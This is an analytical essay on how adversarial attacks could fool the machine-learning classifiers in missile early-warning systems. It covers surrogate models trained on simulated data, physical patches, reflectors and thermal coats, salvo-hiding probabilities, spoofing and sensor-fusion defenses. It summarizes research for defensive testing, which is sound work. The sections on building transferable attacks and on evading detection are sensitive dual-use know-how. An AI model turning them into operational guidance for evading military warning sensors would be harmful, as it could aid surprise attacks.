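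## Testing with a surrogate detector built from simulated data

An adversary that can launch only a few missiles a year could search for blind spots mostly on a surrogate detector and rely on its attacks transferring to the real one. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) studies the strictest form of this approach, in which the attacker never queries the target while designing the attack. Such an adversary uses no missiles and alerts nobody, but it gets no sign of whether its attack would work. The defender can test this, because it has the real model and can build a surrogate much as an outsider would.

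### Why an attack on one model can fool another

Models trained for the same task often rely on the same features. If most cats in two collections of photos have pointed ears and most dogs don't, a classifier trained on either collection will probably use the ears, and blurring the ears will make both classifiers less accurate.

Gradients put a number on this. Two models have similar gradients if the same changes to the input raise the error of both. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, worked out how much an attacker loses by using the surrogate's gradient in place of the target's. For a small change of fixed total size, the fraction of the full effect that remains is:

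cos φ = (∇L̂ · ∇L) / (‖∇L̂‖ ‖∇L‖)

Here L is the target's error, L̂ is the surrogate's error, and φ is the angle between their gradients. If the gradients point the same way, the surrogate is as useful to the attacker as the target itself. At 60 degrees the attack has half its full effect, and at 90 degrees it has none.

Even a poorly aligned surrogate is much better than guessing. A 64 by 64 pixel image has 4,096 values, and a random change to it typically has a cosine of about 0.016 with the target's gradient. A surrogate whose gradient is 81 degrees away from the target's has a cosine of 0.16, so its attack is about ten times as effective as random noise of the same size.

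Alignment is only part of the explanation. Demontis and colleagues also found that a target is easier to fool with any surrogate if the target's error rises steeply with small changes to the input. Developers can reduce this steepness by penalizing complexity during training. Simpler surrogates also tend to work better, because a very complex one may have quirks that depend on its particular training examples, and an attacker may waste effort exploiting a quirk that the target doesn't share.

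Similar training data help to align the surrogate's gradients with the target's. In experiments on CIFAR-10, *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* (2023) found high gradient similarity and high transfer when the surrogate's training distribution matched the target's. Park and colleagues explain that transfer tends to fail when the two models assign different probabilities to the same input, because their gradients then often differ. An attacker who relies on transfer alone can't correct for this mismatch.

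All this concerns small, calculated changes to familiar inputs. Two models can also share a blind spot simply because the same thing was missing from, or wrong in, both sets of training data.

### When both sides use the same physics

Developers who lack recordings of an event have to calculate what a sensor would see. *Infrared signature modelling of a rocket jet plume* (Rialland, Guy and colleagues, 2016) lists what this calculation requires for a rocket: its shape, propellant, combustion and trajectory, the flow of the exhaust, the radiation from gas and particles, and the atmosphere between the plume and the sensor. Few organizations write their own software for every step, so many tools use the same codes.

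MODTRAN is a common choice for simulating the atmosphere. It calculates how much light and heat passes through the air and how much the air emits. The Air Force Research Laboratory developed it with the company Spectral Sciences, according to *Ill-posed Surface Emissivity Retrieval from Multi-Geometry Hyperspectral Images* (2021), which uses MODTRAN's output to train a neural network. ThermoAnalytics' *EO/IR Sensor Simulation* describes a commercial product that uses MODTRAN to show how an aircraft and its exhaust would look from a distance. At least one other infrared simulator also uses MODTRAN, according to *A Comprehensive Survey on Synthetic Infrared Image synthesis* (2024), which recommends such tools for creating training data because real infrared images are scarce.

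Exhaust models also share older code. DSIAC's *Aircraft Engine Exhaust Plume Phenomenology Modeling Improvements for Better HITL Scene Generation* traces a model of the F-16 fighter's exhaust back to the Standard Plume Flowfield code, originally written for missiles. That code also became part of SPIRITS, the US government's standard software for aircraft infrared signatures, which ATA Engineering's *Spectral and In-band Radiometric Imaging of Targets and Scenes* describes. A defense contractor lists Standard Plume Flowfield among its own tools in SURVICE's *Infrared Susceptibility Modeling and Analysis*. DSIAC adds that the developers of many government exhaust models had to simplify the physics because computers were slow. Such simplifications can remain in a model after computers become faster.

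Radar classifiers also depend on simplified physics. *A Weighted Decision-Level Fusion Architecture for Ballistic Target Classification in Midcourse Phase* uses simulated echoes from three metal shapes: a cone, a cylinder and a cone joined to a cylinder. Two laboratories that independently chose such shapes would both leave out whatever makes a real warhead's echo differ from a plain cone's.

None of this shows which codes the developers of a fielded warning model used, and several of these tools are for aircraft. A foreign state may not have SPIRITS, since a group at Johns Hopkins University distributes it. But engineers working from the same textbooks are likely to make similar approximations even if they share no code.

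Comparing two codes is a poor way to find an error they share. OKTAL-SE's *SE PLUME* (2020), a data sheet for a commercial exhaust simulator, says its validation included comparisons with two other codes, one of them NATO's NIRATAM. *The use of SE-WORKBENCH for aircraft infrared signature* (Cathala, Douchin and colleagues, 2010) describes software from the same company whose exhaust radiation step was based on a NIRATAM module. If SE PLUME kept that step, it agrees with NIRATAM partly because it is derived from it. Rialland and colleagues compared their rocket model with flight measurements, which is a much better check.

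Developers of civilian detectors can also check their simulations by testing the trained model on real observations. *Global monitoring of methane point sources using deep learning* (2026) describes a satellite detector trained on simulated methane plumes. Its developers had too few labeled real plumes to compare with the simulations directly, so they argued that the simulations must be realistic because the trained model worked on real observations. The developers of a warning model can make the same argument for test launches and space launches, but nobody can make it for a nuclear attack.

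If both sides use the same simulation code, the surrogate's training data should be more like the target's, which helps changes calculated on the surrogate transfer to the target. But sharing a code also hides the models' shared blind spots from both sides. An effect missing from the simulated training data is also missing from the simulated tests, so both models will appear to work. The side with better real measurements will notice the error first, and that may be the adversary when the missiles are its own.

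### Measuring how much the simulator matters

Camus, Houssay and colleagues (2025) came close to measuring this effect in *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data*. They trained radar classifiers on simulated images of the ten MSTAR vehicles and tested them on real images. They trained one group of classifiers on images from MOCEM, a simulator that searches a vehicle's surface for the few shapes that reflect radar most strongly, and the other on images from Salsa, which traces rays as they bounce around the vehicle. They kept the vehicle models, materials and learning method the same.

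The MOCEM group recognized 80.58 percent of real images and the Salsa group 86.35 percent. Training on both simulators raised accuracy only to 87.91 percent. The simulators may share most of their errors, which would explain the small gain, and both use the same two approximations of how radar waves reflect. But the two groups also had everything else in the experiment in common, which could explain the small gain too, and the researchers didn't report whether the groups failed on the same images. Some failures may have had nothing to do with simulation. For example, the combined models mistook 20 percent of T-72 tanks for T-62s, which look very similar.

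The result also suggests that an outsider could do a lot with simulated data. Camus and colleagues took their vehicle models from the internet, gave them generic materials, and didn't adjust them to match the test images. Their classifier was right nearly 88 percent of the time, even though it wasn't trained on any real radar images. They did use the radar's known characteristics, which are public for MSTAR.

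### From simulated vehicles to real radar images

Peng and colleagues' experiment on SAMPLE's paired images comes closest to the case of an adversary with no access to the defender's data. They trained eleven target models, ranging from small networks for mobile devices to large modern ones, on the 1,345 real images. They trained three surrogates, ResNet-18, the deeper ResNet-34 and the more recent ConvNeXt, only on the simulated images.

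The standard attack, called projected gradient descent, repeats the fast gradient sign method in small steps. The researchers ran ten steps on each simulated image, allowing no pixel to change by more than about 6 percent of its full range. They then added the change to the real image of the same vehicle from the same angle and checked whether each target still labeled it correctly. For comparison, they trained the same three surrogate designs on real images. The attack success rates in the table are averages over the targets, excluding any target identical to the surrogate.

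| Surrogate | Trained on real images | Trained on simulated images | Simulated, after enhancement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 51.87% | 24.97% | 47.36% |
| ResNet-34 | 49.57% | 17.63% | 46.10% |
| ConvNeXt | 53.35% | 39.02% | 52.72% |

Random noise fooled the targets less than 0.2 percent of the time on average, and at most 1 percent for any one target. The surrogates had therefore learned something about the targets' weaknesses, even though their training data included no real images.

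The last column shows the effect of an enhancement that also used no real data. Peng and colleagues could not measure how well their surrogate's gradients matched those of a hidden model. Instead, they added noise to the simulated images to stand in for the unknown differences from real ones, and adjusted the surrogate until the noise changed its gradients less. For ResNet-18, this recovered 83 percent of what the attacker had lost by not having real data.

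That comparison overstates the benefit of the enhancement, because it compares an improved attacker with one using a basic method. A stronger attack reached 79.53 percent with the ResNet-18 surrogate trained on real images and 39.50 percent with the surrogate trained on simulated data. Enhancement raised the latter figure to 49.28 percent, still about 30 percentage points below the result with real images.

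Success rates also varied widely around these averages, depending on the target. The basic ResNet-34 surrogate fooled one small network 6 percent of the time and fooled ConvNeXt 43 percent of the time. When ConvNeXt was the surrogate, its average was good largely because it fooled two targets, one with the same architecture and a Swin Transformer, about 81 percent of the time each. It fooled the other nine an average of 30 percent of the time. An adversary who didn't know the hidden model's type couldn't tell which of these results to expect.

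An adversary couldn't use a surrogate's accuracy to judge how well its attacks would transfer either. Attacks built on ConvNeXt transferred best before enhancement, although it recognized only 46 percent of real images, compared with 66 percent for ResNet-18. When the researchers trained ResNet-18 in a way that raised its accuracy on real images to 91 percent, its attack success rate fell from 25 to 18 percent. A defender should not assume that a rival with an inaccurate detector is harmless.

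### How far the experiment reaches

The setup favored the attacker. Peng and colleagues changed the pixels digitally, and each simulated image had a real twin with the same vehicle in the same position. A real attacker would seldom know the viewing angle so exactly. Camus and colleagues also criticize SAMPLE's narrow arc for leaving out views from directly ahead, behind and to the side. They report that methods for training on simulated images scored almost 95 percent on SAMPLE but dropped to 66 percent under slightly less favorable conditions.

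Peng and colleagues tested some weaker assumptions. Blurring the simulated images or adding speckle weakened the enhanced attack only slightly. Attacks transferred less well when the surrogates and targets were trained on different random portions of the data, though the enhancement still helped. In a trial with 100 images where the attacker could add only three artificial reflections, the success rate was 26 percent on average without the enhancement and 35 percent with it.

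The setup may have favored the defender in one way, because the researchers used all the real images for training and then attacked those same images. Labels tend to be harder to change for images a model was trained on, so the attack might have worked better on new ones. It is hard to say how much this offset the attacker's advantages.

Another difference from missile warning is that Peng's targets learned from real images, while a warning model's examples of nuclear attack have to be simulated. An adversary using similar simulation codes might therefore match the target's training data more closely than Peng's surrogates did. If its codes differed, the two models could depart from reality in different ways, and transfer might be worse. Nobody appears to have published a test of either case with missile plumes.

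Even the enhanced result would be a weak basis for a surprise attack. If the method hid each missile 47 percent of the time and the errors were independent, it would hide all ten missiles in a salvo about once in 1,900 attempts. Shared errors would improve those odds, but the adversary could not know beforehand whether its salvo would go undetected.

### Later results in radar and infrared

In later research, some attacks transferred well and others clearly failed. In *SAIPAS*, attacks designed on a compact radar classifier called AConvNet fooled a different network, AlexNet, 76.9 percent of the time on average, more often than attacks designed on AlexNet itself. Attacks designed on other surrogates worked less well against unfamiliar networks than against the surrogates themselves. MobileNetV2, a small network for mobile devices, was the hardest to fool, whichever surrogate was used. It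 had also been the hardest target for Peng's basic ResNet-18 surrogate, but not for Peng's other two surrogates.

*SRAW-Attack* (2026) argues that because radar images contain sparse information, an effective attack often requires changes large enough for a person to see. That protects a system only if someone looks at the images. *SAR-AE-SFP* (Cui, Duan and colleagues, 2024) used a radar simulator to alter the reflective properties of a simulated vehicle instead of the finished image. It reports significant transfer between models and viewing angles. But its attack images came from the simulator, so the results don't show whether the attack would work on real data, where Peng's success rate fell by half.

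The infrared studies mostly concern pictures of people. *Thermal Topology Collapse* (2026) designed one pattern for each detector using a single set of thermal images, then applied it unchanged to four other sets. On one of these, the patterns worked better than on the original images, and success against the detector YOLOv3 rose from 62 to 77 percent. On another, the patterns worked less well overall, although three detectors still failed more than 70 percent of the time. All the sets contained real images of similar scenes, so they differed less from each other than simulated images differ from real ones.

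*Physical Adversarial Clothing Evades Visible-Thermal Detectors via Non-Overlapping RGB-T Pattern* (2026) attacked detectors that combine an ordinary camera with a thermal one. A pattern designed against several of these detectors at once fooled unfamiliar ones better than a pattern designed against only one. This is a reason not to assume that using two sensors protects a model that combines their data. The result is less relevant to dual phenomenology if crews can compare separate reports from each type of sensor.

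*AirflowAttack* (2026) is a closer match in viewpoint. It uses a surrogate to design a single disturbance that resembles hot, moving air, then applies it to infrared pictures taken from above. Its success rate counts every picture whose label changes, even if the original label was wrong. Peng and colleagues counted wrong labels instead, so an assessor can't compare the two studies' percentages directly.

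Most published work on simulated infrared data is about recognition. *CNN-Based Target Recognition and Identification for Infrared Imaging in Defense Systems* used OKTAL-SE's software to simulate images of tanks, armored cars and trucks, trained classifiers on them, and tested the classifiers on real infrared images. Making the simulated images usually started with real video or measurements of the vehicles. The developers of a warning model may have no such data for a missile that has never flown.

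### Running the test on one's own model

Peng and colleagues point out that defenders can build a stronger imitation adversary than any outsider could, because they know their own sensors and algorithms. To test a warning model, a defender could give a separate team only the information a rival might have and let it train surrogates of different types. The team would need several because success in the radar experiment varied widely between pairs of models.

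The team would design changes on the surrogates and apply them to recordings that the warning model wasn't trained on. It should count only recordings that the model labels correctly before the change, so that ordinary mistakes don't inflate the result. Random changes of the same size provide a lower baseline, and an attack designed directly on the warning model provides an upper one. The gap between the upper baseline and the surrogate's result shows how much an outsider is hindered by not knowing the model.

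| Attack designed on the warning model | Attack from simulated surrogates | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds often | Succeeds often | Secrecy gives little protection |
| Succeeds often | Seldom succeeds | The outsider's ignorance protects the model, and a better surrogate could end that |
| Seldom succeeds | Seldom succeeds | The model resists changes of this type and size |
| Seldom succeeds | Succeeds often | The direct attack was badly designed |

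The last row describes a fault in the test. According to Demontis and colleagues' formula, an attack built on a surrogate can't do better than one that uses the target's own gradient, at least for small changes. If the surrogate attack does do better, as with AlexNet in *SAIPAS*, the direct attack has missed something, and the defender needs to improve the direct attack before trusting any reassuring result.

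A high success rate doesn't prove that anyone could attack the real system, because the changes are digital, but it does mean the defender shouldn't rely on secrecy. A low rate is harder to interpret. A defender using only Peng's basic ResNet-18 attack would have reported 25 percent and missed the 47 percent that the same surrogate reached after enhancement. Small tests also leave uncertainty. If 100 independent attacks all fail, the defender can be 95 percent confident only that the true success rate is below about 3 percent.

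To measure how much sharing simulation codes would help an adversary, the defender could repeat the test with two groups of surrogates, one trained on data from the defender's own simulator and the other on data from a simulator that uses different physics. The choice of simulator is worth protecting if blind spots found with the first group transfer much better to the real detector, but hiding it would achieve little if both groups do equally well.

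These tests still involve calculated changes, so to look for shared blind spots, the defender should compare the mistakes that the models make on unaltered recordings. Suppose the warning model gets 50 of 1,000 real launches wrong and a surrogate gets 100 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, they would both fail on about five. If they both failed on 40, an outsider could use the surrogate's failures to predict most of the warning model's failures without an attack algorithm. The launches must be real, preferably including whole types of missile that the developers left out of training, because simulated launches would contain the same errors as the simulated training data.

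A surrogate that predicts the warning model's mistakes this well would need as much protection as a list of the mistakes themselves.

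## Checking whether a blind spot found on a computer would work in flight

In most of the surrogate experiments, the attacker edited stored images. A missile designer can't reach the defender's stored data, so it would have to produce the same effect with a real rocket, seen by a sensor that somebody else controls. Kortz, Natarajkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing Wireless Sensing with Metasurface-based Physical Deepfakes*, describe the steps in between with a model that they say applies to any sensor:

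event → signal → measurement → features → label

An infrared satellite detects a missile launch from the infrared light that reaches its sensor. The sensor turns this light into a measurement, such as the brightness of each pixel, and software extracts features from the measurement and assigns a label. A digital attack changes the measurement directly, while a physical attacker can change only the launch or its surroundings. Distance, air and sensor noise may wipe out that physical change before it reaches the classifier.

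### RAND's patches and reflectors

Zhang and colleagues tested this gap with adversarial patches, which are printed patterns meant to disrupt a detector. They drove a Jeep through foliage and high desert while a drone filmed it from up to 400 feet. They then used three detectors, each trained on a different set of overhead images, to look for the vehicle in the video. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew everything about the detectors, and they designed the patches to be printable and to work at different scales.

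When Zhang and colleagues added the patches to images digitally, detection fell to nearly zero for all three detectors. On the real Jeep, the patches could still make a detector report two separate objects from a height of 100 feet. Above about that height, the camera could no longer resolve the pattern clearly and the patches stopped working. The researchers estimate that hiding something from distant aircraft might take patches the size of football fields, which would suit only targets that seldom move.

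It would be hard to hide a vehicle from a video camera, even with a patch that fools the detector in 99 percent of frames. At 30 frames a second, the detector would still be right once every 1 / (0.01 × 30) = 3.3 seconds on average. The team thinks a well-designed program could track the vehicle from that, but notes that the figure assumes uncorrelated errors. If the errors bunched together, the patch might work for almost five minutes and then fail for three seconds, which would make the vehicle much harder to track.

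The trial also produced a mistake that nobody had designed. Without any patches, the detector trained on xView often labeled the Jeep a building. Its training images showed mostly built-up areas and it had no class for Jeeps, so this looks like an ordinary blind spot. Unlike the patches, the mistake didn't depend on a fine pattern that the camera had to resolve. The trial is therefore good evidence against calculated patterns at long range, but weaker evidence against blind spots. (The detector still located the Jeep in most frames, so this mistake would not have hidden it.)

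For radar, the team simulated corner reflectors, which are metal plates that meet at right angles and send a radar pulse back toward its source. A reflector one foot wide can have a radar cross section of 500 square meters. The team trained a detector to find and identify the MSTAR vehicles in larger radar scenes, and it reached a mean average precision of 57 percent. When software added a reflector to the center of each vehicle, the score fell to 32 percent. Scattering the reflectors at random left it at 57 percent. After the team retrained the detector to handle centered reflectors, it scored 56 percent with them present.

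Retraining can evidently remove a known weakness, but the defender has to discover it first. Reflectors make that easier because they appear as bright spots on a radar image, which may prompt someone to look more closely.

### Later tests in radar and infrared

According to *SAIPAS*, nobody had physically demonstrated an attack on this kind of radar recognition by 2025. Such an attack is difficult partly because each pixel in the radar image combines many echoes. Cui and colleagues point out that attack methods borrowed from work on ordinary photographs change pixels without establishing how the radar signal would have to change to produce the same result.

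Simulations can at least show how much the attacker needs to know about the viewing angle. *SAIPAS* placed simulated reflectors on and around the MSTAR vehicles to fool a classifier the attacker knew everything about.

| What the attacker knew about the viewing angle | Reflectors | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| The exact angle | 1 | Up to 99.2% |
| The angle to within 45 degrees | 1 | 47.3% |
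| Nothing | 4 | 69.1% |
| Nothing | 8 | 82.2% |

The first figure overstates the attack's success because the researchers tested each reflector's position on the same image they had used to choose it. An attacker who doesn't know the angle can make up much of the loss with extra reflectors, but these take more work to place and are easier to notice.

Infrared researchers have tested real objects. Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Person Detectors in Thermal Images*, sewed and taped 36 small squares of insulation inside a coat. The squares look dark to a thermal camera, and the researchers calculated an arrangement that would stop a detector from recognizing the wearer. They used a method called expectation over transformation, which looks for the pattern δ that maximizes:

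average over t of L(t(x, δ))

Here x is the scene, L is the detector's error, and t is a random change in conditions, such as a small shift of the squares or a different air temperature. The result should work reasonably well across all the conditions the designers included.

| Coat | Missed in simulation | Missed indoors | Missed outdoors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 4.65% | 7.12% | 8.38% |
| Squares placed at random | 38.19% | 26.53% | 23.03% |
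| Squares in the calculated pattern | 86.38% | 80.11% | 76.85% |

The calculated pattern's success rate was only 6 to 10 percentage points lower in the real world than on the computer, a much better result for the attacker than RAND's. But Zhu and colleagues filmed these tests from 3 to 7 meters away. Beyond 8 meters the success rate dropped quickly, as RAND's had with altitude. They also report that above about 30 degrees Celsius, the insulation is nearly as warm as the wearer, so the pattern fades.

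Success fell further on detectors that a pattern wasn't designed against. The researchers designed a second pattern against three detectors at once and tested it on another, DINO. It succeeded 70 percent of the time in simulation and 57 percent on real coats, compared with 26 and 19 percent for the pattern designed against a single detector.

The reusable pattern from *Thermal Topology Collapse* also worked on real pedestrians, who wore it as cold patches and evaded detection 92.59 percent of the time. The patches have smooth, curved outlines because heat spreads and infrared cameras record little detail. *AdvDyn* (2026) likewise warns that sharp boundaries blur in the open and that temperatures drift uncontrollably. It proposes surfaces that electronically change how much heat they radiate, which could let a pattern adapt to its surroundings.

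### What a missile designer can change

Patches and coats have no close equivalent on a missile. A satellite in geosynchronous orbit is about 36,000 kilometers away, so it could not resolve a pattern on the missile's body. It mainly records the plume's brightness, how that brightness changes, and the plume's path.

Physics limits how far an attacker can change a missile's engine or flight path to suit a suspected blind spot. The exhaust of a rocket with thrust F and exhaust speed v carries away kinetic energy at a rate of about Fv/2. For a thrust of a million newtons and an exhaust speed of 2.5 kilometers a second, that is 1.25 gigawatts, comparable to the output of a large power station. Only part of this energy reaches a sensor as infrared light, and different rockets glow differently, but every design needs the thrust. The trajectory is also constrained, because a missile needs a speed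 of around 7 kilometers a second to reach another continent. Changing the engine or the flight path may reduce the missile's range, payload or accuracy.

The defender also chooses the viewing angle. An attacker can calculate this angle from a satellite's orbit, so they would know more than the simulated radar attacker, who did not know it. But the angle changes as the missile climbs and turns, and two satellites may be watching from different directions, so the attack would have to work for both.

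Like the drone's camera, a warning satellite gets many looks at its target. Suppose a sensor looks once a second for three minutes, and the model misses the missile in 99 percent of those looks, independently each time. The chance that it misses all 180 times is only 16 percent. But if the software waits for three detections before making a report, to suppress false alarms, the chance that the missile goes unreported rises to 73 percent. Real errors would probably be correlated, since consecutive looks at the same plume are very similar.

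These limits matter less if the model has a true blind spot for a missile as it normally flies. The missile's designer would not have to change anything, just as nobody had to disguise the Jeep that the xView detector labeled a building. The attacker would still have to learn how the defender's model labels the missile.

### One hundred missiles and one blind spot

An attacker hoping for complete surprise has to hide every missile. If each of n missiles evades detection with probability q, and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all of them do is qⁿ. For 100 missiles and a probability of 99 percent, that is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37 percent. For a 99 percent chance of hiding all 100, each missile would need a 99.99 percent chance of evading detection.

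If one shared blind spot covers every missile, they succeed or fail together, and the chance of hiding them all stays near 99 percent.

An attack success rate can't distinguish independent errors from a shared blind spot, because in both cases the model detects an average of one missile in 100. If the errors are independent, there is a 37 percent chance that it detects none, a 37 percent chance that it detects exactly one, and a 26 percent chance that it detects more. If there is a shared blind spot, it detects none 99 percent of the time and all 100 the other 1 percent.

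Real attacks would probably fall somewhere in between. Let c be the chance that no common cause exposes the whole salvo. If the missiles are otherwise independent, the chance of hiding them all is:

P = c × (q/c)ⁿ

The table keeps q at 99 percent and n at 100, and varies how much of the remaining 1 percent comes from a common cause.

| Share of failures with a common cause | c | Chance that all 100 evade |
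|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 37% |
| Half | 99.5% | 60% |
| Nine-tenths | 99.1% | 90% |
| All | 99% | 99% |

Zhu and colleagues' coats show how both kinds of failure can arise. On a very hot day, the pattern would fade on every coat at once. When a volunteer crossed their arms over the pattern, only that person became easier to detect. All the missiles in an attack would face the same model with the same gaps in its training data, so they would succeed or fail together. Differences in cloud, viewing angle and engine performance could still expose some missiles but not others.

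The attacker can't easily measure how far the model's errors are shared between missiles. Single test launches reveal only the average miss rate, and establishing even a 99 percent miss rate takes 299 straight misses. To learn whether errors are shared, the attacker would have to fire several missiles together and wait for one to be detected. At 99 percent evasion, with four missiles per salvo, the first detection would take an average of about 25 salvos if the errors were independent and 100 if they were fully shared. Both waits would be longer at a higher evasion rate. Only after that detection could the attacker see whether the model had detected one missile or all four.

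Tests with small salvos might also be misleading, because a hundred plumes at once are a different input from four, especially if the software considers how many launches are happening. The only complete test would be to launch a hundred missiles toward the defender, who could not distinguish the test from a real attack.

An attacker with a more modest aim might accept one detection. If errors are independent, the model has a 74 percent chance of detecting at most one of the 100 missiles, and leaders might take a single missile for an accident or a test. But that would help the attacker only until the radars detected the others.

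### Decoys, jamming and false alarms

Conventional deception often works better with less effort. Zhang and colleagues compared a calculated attack on audio with three crude ones, using a program that identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. The calculated attack lowered its accuracy to 70 percent. Adding static lowered it to 56 percent, reducing the sampling rate lowered it to 32 percent, and turning down the volume lowered it to 75 percent. The comparison is slightly unfair because the calculated attack was originally meant to fool transcription software. The calculated attack was harder to spot in the data than the crude ones, but it stopped working when the team sent it over a radio.

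Crude methods also don't depend on a weakness in a particular model. *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation* (2025) describes radio attacks on car radars that create false objects or hide real ones. In one study, researchers carried out such attacks in real surroundings with off-the-shelf equipment. Zhang and colleagues argue that an attacker who can feed false signals into an imaging radar has no reason to use signals that fool only the AI when others could fool people too.

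The cheaper methods attract attention, though, which is a serious drawback for a surprise missile attack. Jamming can keep a radar from tracking a missile, but the operators will probably notice the jamming. In space, lightweight decoys can travel alongside warheads because there is no air to slow them down. They can confuse interceptors, but they make an attack look larger. During boost, a convincing decoy would need its own plume, which in practice means another rocket. These methods could delay or overload a warning system, but they would be a poor way to prevent a warning, so a blind spot could still be valuable to an attacker that needs to go unnoticed.

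Causing a false alarm is much easier than hiding many missiles because one success is enough. If each attempt has a chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n independent attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 1 percent chance per attempt, 100 attempts have a 63 percent chance of causing at least one false alarm. By the same formula, an attempt to hide 100 missiles would probably fail if each missile had an independent 1 percent chance of being detected.

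The attacker may not need to exploit a flaw in the model. Kortz and colleagues used a metasurface, a panel of small reflectors that software can switch, to make Wi-Fi sensors register human activities that weren't happening. They recorded the radio effects of real activities and used the panel to reproduce them. In one test, they adjusted the panel using a separate antenna, without direct access to the sensor's data. A classifier trained only on genuine recordings still gave the intended label 58 percent of the time, compared with 20 percent by chance.

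Imitating an event's signal differs from using an adversarial example, which exploits a weakness in the classifier. A good enough copy would fool even a perfect classifier, because the measurement really does look like the imitated event. Better training would not help, although a second sensor based on different physics might. The experiment required a panel in the same room as the sensor, and nobody could set that up for a satellite. A state can produce a missile-like signal more simply by launching a harmless rocket that resembles a missile.

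Crews routinely dismiss false alarms, so a wrong label from the model would matter only if the crews believed it and the other sensors didn't contradict it. But the attacker could keep trying, since a failed attempt would look to the defender like a harmless event with the correct label.

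## Choosing defenses and pricing them

No known defense removes every weakness of a trained classifier. Wendt compares the field to the early years of cybersecurity and spam filtering, when attackers often beat new protections, and expects defenders to end up with a toolkit rather than a "silver bullet". To choose among these tools, an assessor has to weigh the drawbacks of each, and in missile warning the financial cost may be the smallest of them. A defense that prevents missed attacks may add false alarms, use up some of the few minutes leaders have, or make the system harder to test.

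### Two sensors with different physics

The American system already uses dual phenomenology, but how well this protects it depends on how crews combine the infrared and radar reports. The real figures are secret, but suppose for illustration that each sensor detects 95 percent of missiles and reports 1 percent of harmless events as missiles, and that their errors are independent. If a warning requires both sensors, the system detects 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25 percent of missiles and raises a false alarm for 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01 percent of harmless events. If either sensor is enough, it detects 99.75 percent of missiles and raises a false alarm for 1.99 percent of harmless events.

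| Rule for issuing a warning | Missiles detected | False alarms | Missiles detected if one sensor is fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both sensors | 90.25% | 0.01% | 9.5% |
| Either sensor | 99.75% | 1.99% | 95.5% |
| Any two of three sensors | 99.3% | 0.03% | 91.2% |

The last column covers the case where an adversary has found a blind spot that cuts one sensor's detection rate to 10 percent. A system that requires both sensors then misses nine missiles in ten, even though the other sensor works as well as before. An adversary can therefore prevent confirmation by fooling only the easier sensor.

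Requiring both sensors to report a missile becomes the better defense when the adversary wants a false alarm. Suppose the adversary can make one sensor report 90 percent of certain harmless launches as missiles. A system that accepts either sensor's report would raise an alarm for 90.1 percent of those launches, while one that requires both would raise an alarm for 0.9 percent.

Which rule is better depends on how harmful each error is. Accepting a warning from either sensor, rather than requiring both, adds 9.5 percentage points to the detection rate and 1.98 points to the false alarm rate. In a theater war where half of all suspicious events are real attacks, that is worthwhile if a miss is at least about a fifth as harmful as a false alarm. If only one event in a million is a real attack, a miss has to be about 200,000 times as harmful. That multiple falls to about 23,000 if an adversary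 has already fooled one sensor, because accepting either sensor then adds 86 points to the detection rate.

Crews could apply different rules to different decisions, taking easy, reversible steps after a report from one sensor and waiting for a second before doing anything hard to undo. The second report takes time because radar can't detect a missile until it climbs above the horizon. Hayes reports that the ten redacted measures of theater warning performance concern matters such as the time needed to obtain dual phenomenology, which is confirmation by two different kinds of sensor.

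A third sensor would be the excellent purchase the table suggests only if it relied on a different kind of physics from the other two. A second infrared satellite gives a better view of the plume, but if both satellites feed the same warning model, they may share its blind spot. The United States also has sensors that detect nuclear explosions, but they can confirm an attack only after the first weapon has gone off.

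The figures also depend on the two sensors' errors being independent. If their false alarms had a correlation of just 0.1, requiring both would give a false alarm rate of 0.11 percent, about eleven times the rate in the table. The figures depend on coverage too. Strategic Command grades a sensor type green if it covers 75 percent of the threat area, so two green types might overlap in only half of it, and at most one of them could see a missile in the rest.

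### Attacks on two kinds of sensor at once

In 2022 Zhang and colleagues described adversarial attacks as limited to one type of sensor and expected a mix of sensors to defeat them. A printed patch, for example, would not fool a radar. Research on self-driving cars had already begun to undermine this claim. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey of attacks on robots and vehicles, describes a 2021 experiment by Cao and colleagues in which 3D-printed objects evaded every tested detector that combined a camera with lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. In 2022 Hallyburton and colleagues sent false signals to the lidar alone and compromised all eight perception programs they attacked, including some that also used a camera. In 2024 Li and colleagues used a single object to attack camera, lidar and radar together.

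Other researchers have fooled visible-light and infrared detectors with one patch. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) explains that an attack designed for one of these sensors fails on the other because they form images differently, but both sensors can detect a patch's outline. Its method therefore changes the patch's shape to try to lower both detectors' scores together. *Unified Adversarial Patch for Visible-Infrared Cross-modal Attacks in the Physical World* (2023) claims to present the first attack on two sensor types that works on a real object. Given Cao's experiment, that can be true only for visible light and infrared. *Two-stage optimized unified adversarial patch for attacking visible-infrared cross-modal detectors* (2023) puts the cost of materials at no more than $5.

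An attacker can also try to make both sensors detect the same false object. *Cross-Modal Phantom* (2026) proposes projecting a false object into a camera with an infrared laser while interfering electronically with the lidar. Its experiment tested only the last step, by inserting the object into stored camera and lidar data at matching positions. It is still unknown whether anyone could produce both signals on a road at the same moment.

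These attacks work partly because a car's sensors observe the same object from nearly the same place at the same time. A warning satellite detects the hot plume during boost, while a radar detects the missile's body minutes later from another direction. A change that dims the plume need not affect the radar echo. An adversary would probably have to fool each sensor separately, which is a good reason to keep the two sensors' classifications separate until late in the process. If developers instead trained one model on the combined data, an error in one sensor's data could spoil the joint result, as in Hallyburton's experiment.

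Defenders can measure that risk before choosing a design. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a suitable test, which simulates eight attacks on a camera and three on a radar, each of adjustable strength. The developers of a warning system could degrade one sensor's data step by step, leave the other's intact, and record how quickly detection worsens.

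Dual phenomenology has another limit, which better sensors would not remove. If a state launches a harmless rocket that resembles a missile, both sensors will correctly report a rocket, but they can't show why it was launched. Radar helps by showing where the rocket is heading, but a rocket on an ambiguous course could still pass both checks.

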